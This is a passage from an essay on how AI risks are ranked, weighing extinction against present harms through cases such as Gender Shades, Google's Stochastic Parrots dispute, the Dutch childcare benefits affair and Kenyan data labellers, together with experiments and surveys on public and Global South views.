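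A company could reply that discrimination is already illegal in many countries and that it tests for bias under other policies. This would be a good answer if outsiders could see those policies and courts enforced the law wherever the company sells its models. Otherwise, the company could easily write a trigger, such as a promise to withdraw a model from use in hiring if it rejected equally qualified applicants from one group much more often than from another.

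Silva and Oduro also think these frameworks narrow research, because the frameworks determine which tests get built, and tests affect which work gets funded and published. Their figures don't show this yet. Harm to people appeared in 10.6% of safety papers in 2020–22 and 11.3% in 2023–25, although safety gained much of its institutional influence in 2023. The share was already low before the frameworks could have had much effect.

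### Counting deaths and extinction separately

A ranking can avoid hidden exchange rates between harms by scoring unlike harms separately. Deaths are the best candidate for a separate score, since people everywhere agree that they are bad and deaths from different causes, such as cyberattacks and faulty medical tools, can be added together. If the Delphi experts had estimated the chance of a million deaths separately from the chance of a $100 billion loss, readers could have compared their answers with the forecasting tournament's much more easily.

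Extinction arguably deserves a separate column in a ranking because nobody would be left to recover or learn from it. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, has argued that no other issue matters once everyone is dead. This supports giving extinction special attention, but it does not settle how much to spend on preventing it if the chance is tiny.

Cremer and Kemp sharply criticise the usual definitions, but they provide some of the best support for listing extinction separately. They think most people would agree that extinction should be avoided, and that disagreement begins when researchers add lost potential. They cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who holds that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because billions of people would never be born. She and a longtermist could both accept an extinction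 column and still disagree about its weight. Journalists have often reported Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe within a century as the chance of extinction, although it includes outcomes that people would survive. A separate extinction figure would also prevent this mistake.

Here are three invented risks over the same ten years:

| Risk | Expected deaths among people now alive | People wrongly jailed | Chance of extinction |
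|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty face recognition | 50 | 40,000 | 0 |
| Faulty triage tool | 20,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Runaway AI | 8,000 | 0 | One in a million |

Each risk comes first in one column. To merge the columns, a panel would have to decide how many wrongful jailings are as bad as one death. Face recognition would rank above the triage tool only if the panel set that number at about two, which few people would accept. Runaway AI would rank above both if the panel counted the 10¹⁶ people who might be born, since its expected loss would rise from 8,000 lives to about 10 billion. If the columns stay separate, a reader who rejects that number or the counting of future people can still use the figures.

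Deaths alone are not a neutral measure. A panel that published only the deaths column would rank face recognition last and not show that 40,000 people had gone to jail. It would also give more weight to harms in countries that record deaths well. Counting deaths separately is therefore justified only if the panel publishes the other columns too.

A panel may also decide too early which risks are existential. Cremer and Kemp warn that researchers can't cleanly separate disasters that could end humanity from those that couldn't, because smaller disasters can set off larger ones. A panel can allow for this by estimating the chance of extinction for every risk on its list, even if most of the estimates are close to zero.

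## Whether affected people's testimony was discounted

A severity scale can include discrimination or trauma and still produce low scores for them if the rankers disbelieve the people who report these harms. Journalists, researchers and official inquiries have documented four cases in enough detail to ask who reported what, how the audience reacted, and whether it would have treated other speakers the same way. The audiences were companies and a tax office, and none was compiling an AI risk ranking, but rankers depend on the records such organisations leave. All four cases became famous because somebody eventually listened, so they cannot show how often such reports are ignored.

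### Gender Shades

When the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, who is dark-skinned, was a student at MIT, she had trouble getting software to detect her face. This inspired the master's thesis she began in 2016, according to *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, a history from the Algorithmic Justice League, which she founded. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial systems, from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++, that guess from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. They used official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, and a dermatologist settled the skin-type labels. The systems misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

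Engineers could have missed this in good faith. Only 4.4% of the people in Adience, a standard test set at the time, were darker-skinned women. A system that was wrong about 34.7% of them and 0.8% of everyone else would have had an overall error on Adience of 0.044 × 34.7 + 0.956 × 0.8 ≈ 2.3%, which looks excellent. On Buolamwini and Gebru's set, where 21.3% of the people were darker-skinned women, the same system would have had an error of 8.0%. If a woman had told the company that its software did not work for her, the company could have cited its accuracy of almost 98% on Adience.

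The auditors sent their results to the three companies in December 2017 and published them two months later. All three companies released new versions within seven months. In August 2018 Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test and measured the gap in error between the best-served and worst-served groups:

| Company | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
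| Face++ | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Microsoft | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |

They also tested Amazon's software, which misclassified 31.4% of the darker-skinned women. Amazon reacted very differently. Matt Wood, a senior manager in its cloud division, accused the researchers of spreading "false and misleading conclusions" through the press, according to Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019). Buolamwini said she had not expected such hostility. A group of researchers that included Yoshua Bengio defended her.

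Amazon's technical objection was that she had tested the wrong thing. *Note to Press* (2019), from the American technology-policy think tank ITIF, explains that facial analysis guesses features such as gender or age, while facial recognition decides whether two pictures show the same person. The objection is fair, because an error rate for guessing gender does not measure how often police software picks out the wrong suspect. Her defenders replied that bias in one kind of system was a reason to worry about the other. In December 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested facial recognition directly and found that many systems made more false matches for some racial groups.

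Amazon had also said that police should use only matches with at least 99% confidence. Biometric Update reported in *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed* that a sheriff's office using the software had told a reporter it set no threshold. In 2020, after protests over the murder of George Floyd, Amazon suspended police use of the software.

Prejudice may have played a part in Amazon's reaction, but IBM, Microsoft and Face++ received the same kind of evidence from the same researchers and improved their products. Amazon was promoting its system to police forces, which gave it a commercial reason to attack the results whoever had produced them. Buolamwini also got an official hearing, submitting a written statement to a committee of the US House of Representatives (Buolamwini 2019). The case is better evidence that she needed a new dataset,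 a dermatologist's help and MIT's backing to be believed.

### The "Stochastic Parrots" dispute

In 2020 Timnit Gebru was co-leading Google's ethical AI team. With the linguist Emily Bender and others, she wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which warned that large language models use a great deal of energy, absorb dominant and often bigoted views from the internet, and produce fluent text that readers mistake for understanding. Google managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. She set conditions for staying, and Google said it accepted her resignation, but Gebru says Google fired her.

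Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, objected that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased, and that the team had submitted it too late for proper review. Both could be good objections if Google applied them to everyone. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, wrote that reviewers had always checked his own papers for sensitive disclosures and never for the quality of the literature review. If his experience was typical, Google held Gebru to a stricter standard. Prejudice could explain this, but so could a desire to protect a product, since language models were already important to Google's search engine. Google investigated her departure but didn't publish its findings, so outsiders can't settle the question.

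Later evidence supports some of the paper's warnings. Jecker and colleagues cite a preliminary study in which GPT-4 gave different diagnoses and treatment recommendations depending on a patient's race or gender. They also mention a lawyer whom a US court fined $5,000 in 2023 for a brief citing precedents that ChatGPT had invented. The paper's picture of language models as parrots, which string words together without grasping their meaning, is much more disputed, but a company could reject it and still act on the warnings.

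The paper's authors had a different complaint in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, Tegmark's organisation, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and its first footnote cited *Stochastic Parrots* as evidence of danger. The paper's authors agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought it steered the debate towards imaginary digital minds and ignored exploited workers, stolen data and the concentration of power. The letter's writers trusted the paper enough to cite it, but they used it to support a priority that its authors rejected. The authors slightly overstated their case, since the letter also mentioned propaganda and lost jobs.

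### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Between about 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused an estimated 26,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. Some had only forgotten a signature or paid slightly too little of their own share of the childcare costs. The authority often demanded all the money back, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. Parents protested to officials and judges for years, mostly without success. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry concluded that they had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month.

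The evidence of prejudice is strongest here. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a model the Dutch tax authority used to score applications for fraud risk. Not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score, and the officials who reviewed high-scoring applications received no explanation of the score. The Dutch data protection regulator judged this use of nationality discriminatory, and in 2022 the government acknowledged institutional racism at the authority.

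Misreading statistics could have produced some of the same disbelief. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 applications are fraudulent, and that a model flags 80% of the fraudulent ones and 10% of the honest ones. It flags 160 fraudulent applications and 980 honest ones, so only 14% of the flagged parents have committed fraud. An official who assumed that flagged parents were lying would be wrong in about six of every seven cases, even if the model ignored nationality. The rules were also harsh on everyone, since for years the courts accepted that a small error could cost a family its whole benefit. Prejudice influenced which parents officials suspected, and the rules made that suspicion ruinous.

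The affair matters to rankings because it distorted the records. Anyone who used official Dutch figures in 2015 to estimate the harms of automated decisions would have counted many of these families as fraud cases. A ranking based on those figures would have reflected the tax authority's disbelief of the families, even if the panel had no prejudice of its own.

### Data workers in Kenya

In January 2023 *Time* magazine reported that OpenAI had paid Sama, an outsourcing company, to have workers in Nairobi label descriptions of child sexual abuse, murder and torture. OpenAI needed the labels to train a filter for ChatGPT. The workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. They described lasting distress and inadequate counselling, while Sama said it offered individual and group sessions. Some workers later petitioned Kenya's parliament to investigate.

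The best medical evidence comes from a related group, people in Nairobi who had moderated Facebook posts for Sama. In a lawsuit against Facebook's owner, Meta, a Kenyan psychiatrist reported in 2024 that he had diagnosed more than 140 of them with post-traumatic stress disorder. They were claimants who had volunteered for assessment, so the figure doesn't show how common the disorder is among moderators, let alone among people who label text. But the diagnoses make the data workers' account more believable.

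It is hard to find anyone who plainly disbelieved these workers. A company that arranges counselling expects the work to be distressing. The comparison with American moderators is more telling. They made similar complaints, and Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay them $52 million. In Kenya, Meta argued that the local courts had no authority over it, and the courts rejected that argument. Complaints about the same injury brought much less to Kenyan moderators than to American ones. Meta may have thought less of Kenyan workers, or it may have taken American courts more seriously because they could do it more damage.

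The workers who spoke to *Time* did so anonymously because they feared for their livelihoods. Their caution resembles the smothering that Dotson describes, in which speakers hold back because they expect they won't get a fair hearing, except that these workers may have expected their employer to believe them and fire them anyway. Even with an open-minded panel, a consultation would have to protect their jobs before it could learn anything from them.

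### Whether a lower rank is a discount

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about its dangers. When CNN asked him about Gebru's earlier warnings, he said that her concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as the prospect of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over. Tegmark's argument that no other issue matters once everyone is dead also puts extinction above bias.

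Neither man had to disbelieve Gebru to say this, because ranking a harm lower does not by itself discount the testimony about it. Hinton could accept every number in *Gender Shades* and still think extinction worse, just as a doctor can believe two patients and treat one first. He later told *Rolling Stone* that discrimination was happening now and needed urgent attention.

Still, the witness's evidence cannot change a ranking like Hinton's. If *Gender Shades* had found an error rate of 60% instead of 34.7%, his order would have been the same, because no amount of misclassification compares with everyone dying. Researchers who notice this may reasonably feel that nobody is listening. The panel could respond by publishing the figure it used for the lower harm, with its source. If that figure is well below what the evidence supports, the panel has discounted their evidence, but if it is right,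 the disagreement is about how to weigh extinction.

### Warnings dismissed as science fiction

People who worry about AI catastrophe complain that others dismiss them too. The philosopher Huw Price, in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), objects to a *Nature* editorial that told readers to stop talking about an AI doomsday and called narratives about existential risk "fearmongering". He also criticises a *Washington Post* article that described the risk as "purely hypothetical" and quoted critics who said the claims sounded more like religion than research. Tumilty (2024), in *A Sleight of Hand*, writes that talk of existential risk "conjures thoughts of sci-fi fantasies rather than realities". Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* were milder. One thought that Bostrom and Tegmark told wonderful stories, but that a risk was not the greatest just because it was easy to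 tell a story about.

Some of these are reasons to doubt the warnings, and others are reasons to doubt the people who give them. It is relevant that a risk is hypothetical, because nobody has observed the event, though this is true of every unprecedented risk. Whether the argument is sound doesn't depend on whether a film once had a similar plot or whether believers gather at elite universities. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) records the related charge that worrying about the distant future is elitist. Someone who rejects a labeller's report because of where she comes from has not looked at the evidence, and someone who rejects an extinction estimate because its writer went to Stanford makes the same mistake.

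The consequences are less alike. In 2023, as Price notes, people were discussing the question in the White House and at 10 Downing Street, but the labellers in Nairobi had no such access. Contempt for "doomers" is probably an incidental injustice in Fricker's sense, but it can still lead a panel to miss evidence. Price thinks the bar for investigating a risk should be low when the possible damage is enormous, which gives critics a reason to read the arguments even if they expect to reject them.

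### Jecker and colleagues and their critics

Price asks why people can't care about both extinction and present harms. Jecker and colleagues think that, in practice, people give extinction too much weight because it makes headlines, and neglect harms that are happening now. The harms they list are biased algorithms, invented facts, the displacement of creative work, misinformation and threats to privacy. They compare worry about AI extinction to a Buddhist tale in which a hare feels a fruit fall on its head, decides that the world is ending and starts a stampede.

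They also argue that if pandemics, nuclear war and climate change are at least as likely as AI to end civilisation, it is inconsistent to halt AI while doing little about them. They add that halting AI would delay benefits such as new antibiotics. They object on epistemic grounds to presenting a mostly Western, utilitarian ethics as everyone's. In the African ethics of *ubuntu*, for instance, people may give some priority to members of their own community, including those alive now. They conclude that extinction should be taken seriously alongside everything else.

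Their evidence for diversion is thinner than their evidence for the present harms. They cite a 2023 *Nature* poll of 1,600 scientists about AI tools in research, in which 69% worried about reliance on pattern recognition without understanding and 58% about entrenched bias. They take this as a sign that immediate harms trouble many people. But it also suggests that headlines about extinction had not distracted these scientists, although a poll about research tools was unlikely to bring up that subject.

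The *Journal of Medical Ethics* published at least five replies. Leonard Fleck agreed that extinction is a distraction and called it a dangerous one in health care, where AI already raises urgent questions of justice. Hongnan Ye argued that medicine exists to relieve suffering and make health more equal, whether or not anyone builds more powerful AI. Tumilty argued that longtermists count unlimited numbers of future people and so let uncertain benefits outweigh concrete harms to people alive now, which tends to suit the interests of technology's leaders. Corsico's *Existential risk and the justice turn in bioethics* (2024) defended asking who is making an argument, which journals already do when they require writers to declare conflicts of interest.

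In the reply that bears most directly on diversion, Aorigele Bao and Yi Zeng argued that extinction attracts a great deal of attention but no matching share of money or practical work. They thought it would be better to use that attention to interest people in AI ethics as a whole. If they are right, the headlines have taken little from present harms except media coverage. Testing this would require data on budgets rather than a survey of opinions. In their response, *Stoking fears of AI X-Risk (while forgetting justice here and now)* (2024), Jecker and colleagues accepted many of the commentators' points and concentrated on the tension between extinction and present justice.

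### The distraction argument

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* lists four supposed effects that critics usually rely on when they say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Such talk is supposed to attract investment to AI, let executives dominate policy debates, help companies turn public discussion towards the future, and lead politicians to legislate for future systems instead of present ones. One of the paper's seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which has an interest in the answer, so the paper's evidence matters more than its conclusion.

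Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022 and reached $25.2 billion. The paper considers it more likely that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the alarm, which seems right, since investors had a new product to look at. The paper also notes that Google's chief executive called inaccurate and biased pictures from its Gemini image generator "unacceptable" and took the feature offline, and that whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive contracts to keep staff from reporting safety risks to regulators. The OpenAI accusation shows at most that a company may prefer to keep quiet about risks rather than raise alarm.

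In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. If his main concern had been extinction, he would probably have done the reverse. But one governor's choices cannot show how much time legislators would have spent on discrimination if nobody had mentioned extinction.

*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* concedes that some trade-offs are real. Removing bias from training data makes sense to someone who worries about discrimination, but it may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. The survey's bolder reply is that exposing one danger makes people more alert to similar ones, a psychological claim that an experiment can test.

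### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines and opening paragraphs, one about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, one about its immediate harms, and one about its benefits. The control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

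Participants then rated outcomes of each kind. In the third experiment they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. The distraction hypothesis predicts that people who read about extinction will give immediate harms lower ratings than the control group does. These are the differences between the two groups:

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted *P* |
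|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
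| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

*P* is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Testing that many at the usual 5% threshold would produce three or four false alarms on average, so they adjusted the *P* values upwards.

Six of the seven differences for immediate harms are positive, the opposite of what distraction would produce, although only the first is clearly distinguishable from chance. The exception is a fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which just missed the threshold for statistical significance. Hoes and Gilardi found no such fall in the larger third experiment, which they ran partly to check whether earlier results held up, and they conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction. Their results only weakly support the survey's bolder reply, since the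 increase in concern about immediate harms shrank when they repeated the test.

Participants also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, and that AI was more capable of causing them, whichever headlines they had read. So the headlines did not reverse the order of the risks, but they may have narrowed the gap. In the third experiment, the existential headlines raised the rating for existential harm by 0.25 on the five-point scale and the rating for immediate harm by 0.12. With a narrower gap, someone dividing a fixed budget might move a little money towards preventing extinction without worrying any less about bias.

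The experiments measured reactions to five headlines on a single occasion, so they cannot show what happens when newspapers run one story instead of the other for years. The participants were paid volunteers in two rich countries, so the results are weak evidence about Kenya. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes is careful to say that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

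### Funding and legislation

Institutions could be distracted even if individual readers are not. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, says that the experiments count against a simple version of the distraction claim but do not settle who sets agendas, where funding goes or what regulators attend to. It also cites an argument that influential governance agendas can leave documented harms in a "visibility gap".

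Whether talk of extinction distracts a funder from present harms depends on how distraction is measured. Suppose a foundation spends $10 million on AI, including $6 million on present harms. After a year of headlines about extinction, it spends $20 million, including $7 million on present harms. The share spent on present harms has fallen from 60% to 35%, but the amount has risen by $1 million. A critic could answer that the foundation would have spent $9 million on present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction. To test this, researchers would need to compare the foundation with similar ones that never took up extinction, and track grants starting before 2023.

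Legislators' time is harder to expand than a foundation's budget. If a parliamentary committee holds 20 hearings a year and devotes eight to extinction risk, it has 12 left for everything else. Researchers could count hearings and bills, but they would also have to read them, because a law that requires companies to report incidents might cover both a wrongful arrest and a system that escapes its developers' control.

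## Whether other people would rank the risks differently

If data labellers in Nairobi would rank AI's risks in the same order as the Delphi experts, adding them to the panel would make it fairer but wouldn't change what a funder who read the ranking would spend money on. Critics who say that excluding people distorts rankings therefore need evidence that those people would rank the risks differently.

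Evidence that they are more worried is not enough, since people who worry more about every risk may still put the same one first.

### What Global South researchers argue

Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), in *Decolonial AI*, analyse AI in terms of coloniality, the patterns of power that outlast colonial rule. They criticise the Asilomar principles, ethical guidelines for AI from 2017 that focused on autonomous weapons and on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most tasks). They call both issues critical, but object that the guidelines ignored how conflict zones in developing countries feel the risks to peace and security first. They could therefore accept the Delphi panel's high ranking of the risk from weapons and still want a different account of it.

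They also examine practices that they see as continuing colonial ones, including biased decision systems in policing and welfare, badly paid labelling work, and software trials in countries with weak legal protection. Their main example of such trials is the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, which developed election tools in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017, partly because data protection there was weaker than in Britain. It meant to use the tools later in American and British elections. They ask why the company's conduct became an international concern only once it affected Western democracies. A panel in Nairobi might have put election manipulation near the top of its list sooner than one in London.

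In *At the Tensions of South and North*, Png (2022) lists concerns that she thinks the dominant debate neglects. Poorer countries depend on a few foreign companies for digital infrastructure and on standards that others write. AI's supply chains harm the people who mine its minerals and label its data, and companies test unfinished systems on people in the Global South.

Png's worry about monopolies fits under power centralization on the Delphi study's list, so she might agree with the panel's high ranking of that risk but disagree about what it should include. Miners' injuries are harder to place. Someone compiling the list could put them under inequality, but an expert thinking about lost office jobs would probably overlook them there.

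Neither work scores or ranks the risks, or argues that extinction is unlikely. Png says the agendas of North and South are not inherently opposed. These works give a panel good reasons to add entries or divide existing ones, but they don't show where their writers would rank extinction.

Png also warns against treating the Global South as one voice. She writes of "Souths" with different governments, levels of development and interests. Some people there hope that AI will let their countries skip stages of development, while others expect a new form of colonial exploitation. A government may want national control of data, while an Indigenous people within its borders wants control of its own data. When Png wrote with Mohamed and Isaac, she was at Oxford and they worked at DeepMind in London. The three name "speaking for the oppressed" as a pitfall of their own approach. They also describe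 data labelling as a complicated case, because it can bring flexible work and economic development as well as low pay.

Not all the examples come from poor countries. In New Zealand, the government first aimed a system for predicting child abuse at Māori families. In New Orleans, the data company Palantir tested predictive policing without public approval, and the burden fell mostly on African Americans. A panel with a member from every continent could still leave out both groups.

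### African work on catastrophic risk

Some African researchers want more attention to catastrophic risk. The ILINA Program in Nairobi supports Africans who work on global catastrophic risks, including those from advanced AI. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) proposes an African AI safety institute and safety tests in African languages. It stresses risks such as deepfakes in elections, lost jobs and dependence on foreign companies, so it uses the vocabulary of AI safety for many of the harms that Png describes.

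Gitobu (2025), writing for the youth campaign group Encode, argues for including the Global South in international AI rules on grounds that should appeal to people worried about either kind of risk. If the rules leave it out, companies can move their riskier activities to wherever regulation is weakest. Gitobu also thinks rich countries could learn from the South's experience of managing AI risks in informal economies, where people work without contracts or official records.

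People in poorer countries could have their own reasons to rank catastrophes highly. A pandemic engineered with AI would probably kill a larger share of patients where hospitals have little oxygen and few beds. A doctor in Kampala might therefore give engineered pandemics a higher severity score than a doctor in Boston would. Or she might score them lower, if she sees so many preventable deaths every week that a hypothetical pandemic seems less urgent. A panel would have to ask doctors like her to find out.

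However, asking them does not necessarily give them any influence. Png describes a "paradox of participation", in which organisers include more people but the distribution of money and decision-making power stays the same. *Towards Building AI Governance from a Global South Perspective*, a report by the Paraguayan digital rights organisation TEDIC, draws on meetings with more than 500 participants. It similarly concludes that civil society from the Global South has a largely symbolic role at the international AI summits.

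### What newspapers report

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* compares countries by their news coverage of AI. It uses English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024 that mentioned any of 41 AI-related terms and appeared in national news outlets with a published rating of political bias. The 42,853 articles that could be downloaded came from 27 countries. OpenAI's GPT-4o found 16,312 articles that described negative impacts, summarised those impacts and sorted them into categories.

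Of the 16,312 articles, 50.6% mentioned societal risks, which include job losses, financial instability, deception and election interference. Legal and rights-related risks, such as privacy violations and discrimination, appeared in 32.9%. Cognitive risks, such as overreliance, appeared in 14.2%, unsafe content in 8.3%, existential risks in 7.2% and environmental risks in 1.9%. An article could count in several categories.

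| Region | Articles collected | Share of harm articles that mention societal risks |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 1,693 | 55.6% |
| Asia | 10,413 | 48.6% |
| Europe | 7,081 | 52.2% |
| Middle East | 1,488 | 43.0% |
| North America | 20,322 | 50.9% |
| Oceania | 1,842 | 50.2% |

African newspapers covered societal risks more than newspapers in any other region did, and existential risks less. Existential risks appeared in 9.0% of European articles, 6.7% of North American ones, and a smaller share of African ones. Critics of extinction talk would predict this pattern, but the differences are small. Societal risks ranked first and legal risks second in every region.

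The African figure for existential risks also depends on very few articles. If African newspapers reported harms as often as the average, they supplied about 640 of the 16,312 articles, and fewer than 6.7% of those, or at most 43, were about existential risk. The African articles came from Nigeria, South Africa, Kenya and Uganda. The sample contains nothing from Latin America, and 43% of the articles are from the United States. The study covers only English, so it misses newspapers in Swahili, Hausa, Arabic and French.

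GPT-4o's labels add some uncertainty. The authors sorted 1,060 of the summaries themselves, and the model's labels matched theirs in only 64% of cases. The model put about 48 summaries under existential risk where the authors had put 38, so the true share of such articles is probably somewhat below 7.2%. The model's instructions mistakenly defined existential threats as unequal access to AI, repeating another category's definition almost word for word. The model still found 95% of the existential cases, so it seems to have relied on the category's name.

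Politics seems to matter more than geography. In Oceania, 23.1% of articles in right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk, although the sample contained few such outlets. Across all regions, the figure was 9.1% for right-leaning outlets and 6.8% for left-leaning ones. A panel with one member from each continent, all on the political left, might therefore represent its readers less well than its organisers expected.

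Newspaper coverage is only weak evidence of what people think. Researchers have suggested that editors' shared preference for certain kinds of story and the technology industry's influence may have made coverage more alike across countries. If a newspaper in Lagos reprints an agency report written in London, that report is poor evidence of what Nigerians fear.

### What people tell pollsters

Asking people directly avoids this problem, but researchers have asked some populations far more often than others. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI. Of these, 28.3% covered the United States, 9.6% Germany and 5.6% India. The review also found that artificial general intelligence was almost absent from the studies, which makes it hard to compare how people in different countries rank present harms against extinction.

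Frimpong (2024) reviewed the literature by region in *Cultural and Regional Influences on Global AI Apprehension*. Western worries include privacy, jobs and existential risk, while African worries centre on inequality, unemployment and dependence on Western companies. This seems to match the difference critics expect, but the review covers only work in English and depends on what other scholars chose to study. Extinction may be missing from the African worries because researchers didn't ask about it.

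In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, report that 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Women and people on lower incomes worried more than average about AI's negative effects. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that better-off people see AI as part of a system that works for them, while people who already distrust institutions see it as another thing that happens to them. This explanation is plausible, but the survey did not test it.

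They also say that, in various polls, around 60% of people are concerned about losing control of AI. This figure alone doesn't show that the public worries about runaway AI as much as about jobs, because people can be concerned about both but more concerned about one. Imagine ten people, of whom six are mildly concerned about runaway AI and five are extremely concerned about their jobs, with three people in both groups. If a pollster asks whether they are concerned about each risk, six say yes for runaway AI and five for jobs. If the pollster asks which risk concerns them most, five choose jobs and three choose runaway AI.

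Trippenbach and colleagues ran a second survey, of 1,063 Americans, in October 2025 that made people choose between messages about AI. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about inequality and mental health did worse. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. Among people aged 18 to 24, it came fourth out of six.

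This resembles the Delphi ranking more than critics might expect. The Delphi experts also put weapons well above AI systems that pursue their own goals, though they were judging severity and the American public was judging messages. A message can fail for reasons unrelated to how bad or likely the danger is. Someone who thinks extinction is the worst possible outcome may still find a message about it useless because she cannot imagine how a petition would help prevent it. Wording also affects the scores. One message about a chatbot therapist lowered the score of the whole mental health theme, which would otherwise have been about average.

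The results are also a poor guide to whether Black and white Americans would choose differently, because the team weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote, but not by race.

Small changes in a question can change the answers a lot. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 32% of American workers expected AI to reduce their own job opportunities in the long run, and a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would permanently put too many people out of work. Pew's respondents were predicting their own prospects, while the Reuters/Ipsos respondents were saying whether they were concerned about everybody's. A panel that wanted the public to estimate how likely a risk is should use a question like Pew's.

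Another survey, conducted in 2023, had 122 Germans judge both how likely various effects of AI were and how bad they would be. Cybersecurity was their most critical concern, and they thought threats to their careers and personal lives were unlikely. The sample is far too small to represent Germany, but rating both likelihood and severity comes closer to ranking risks than answering a question about concern does.

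### Experts and the public in the same survey

In 2024 Pew put the same questions to more than 5,000 American adults and more than 1,000 people who had published work on AI. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public.

Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, found a similar gap in a smaller and less representative sample. They recruited participants through university email lists, social media and a website where people exchange survey answers, and kept 212 members of the public and 76 practitioners, who were academics and industry professionals working on AI. Most were European, and 30% of the public respondents worked in technology. These are the shares who gave negative answers:

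| Question, shortened | Public | Practitioners |
|---|---|---|
| How do you perceive AI's impact on society now? | 83% | 46% |
| How do you perceive its impact changing in the long term, for example over ten years? | 77% | 51% |

The question about the long term is ambiguous. Someone who expects AI to go on doing the same great damage it does now might answer "negative" because of the damage or "neutral" because nothing will change. Loakman and Lin also compared their long-term results, in which 33% of practitioners and 10% of the public gave positive answers, with Pew's. In both surveys, the share of optimists was about 3.3 times as high among people who work on AI as among the public, though Loakman and Lin's respondents were gloomier overall.

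The survey's most useful result for rankings comes from two questions that asked people to pick the areas where AI's overall impact is positive and those where it is negative. The public was much more negative than practitioners, and 56% of the public could not name any area that AI improves, compared with 21% of practitioners. But the two groups broadly agreed on which areas were better or worse than others. The reliability of information came out worst, and false information is also among the Delphi panel's five most severe risks.

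On this evidence, replacing some practitioners with members of the public would raise overall concern more than it would change the order of the risks. But respondents could choose only from areas that Loakman and Lin had listed, and the survey did not ask about extinction. It also did not reach rural communities with little access to technology or anyone who could not read English, the people whose absence critics care about most.

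Both surveys also complicate the idea that working on AI makes people exaggerate its dangers, since people in the field are on average more hopeful about it than everyone else. Critics who think technologists overrate the risk of extinction must mean a particular group of technologists.

### The white male effect

Critics often describe that group by race and sex. VentureBeat's *Building AI for the Global South* quotes a 2019 paper arguing that AI designed for the South by "privileged white men" will fit badly at best. The paper is about design, but critics make a similar complaint about rankings. Research on risk perception complicates that complaint, because white men in the United States tend to think the world is safer than other people do.

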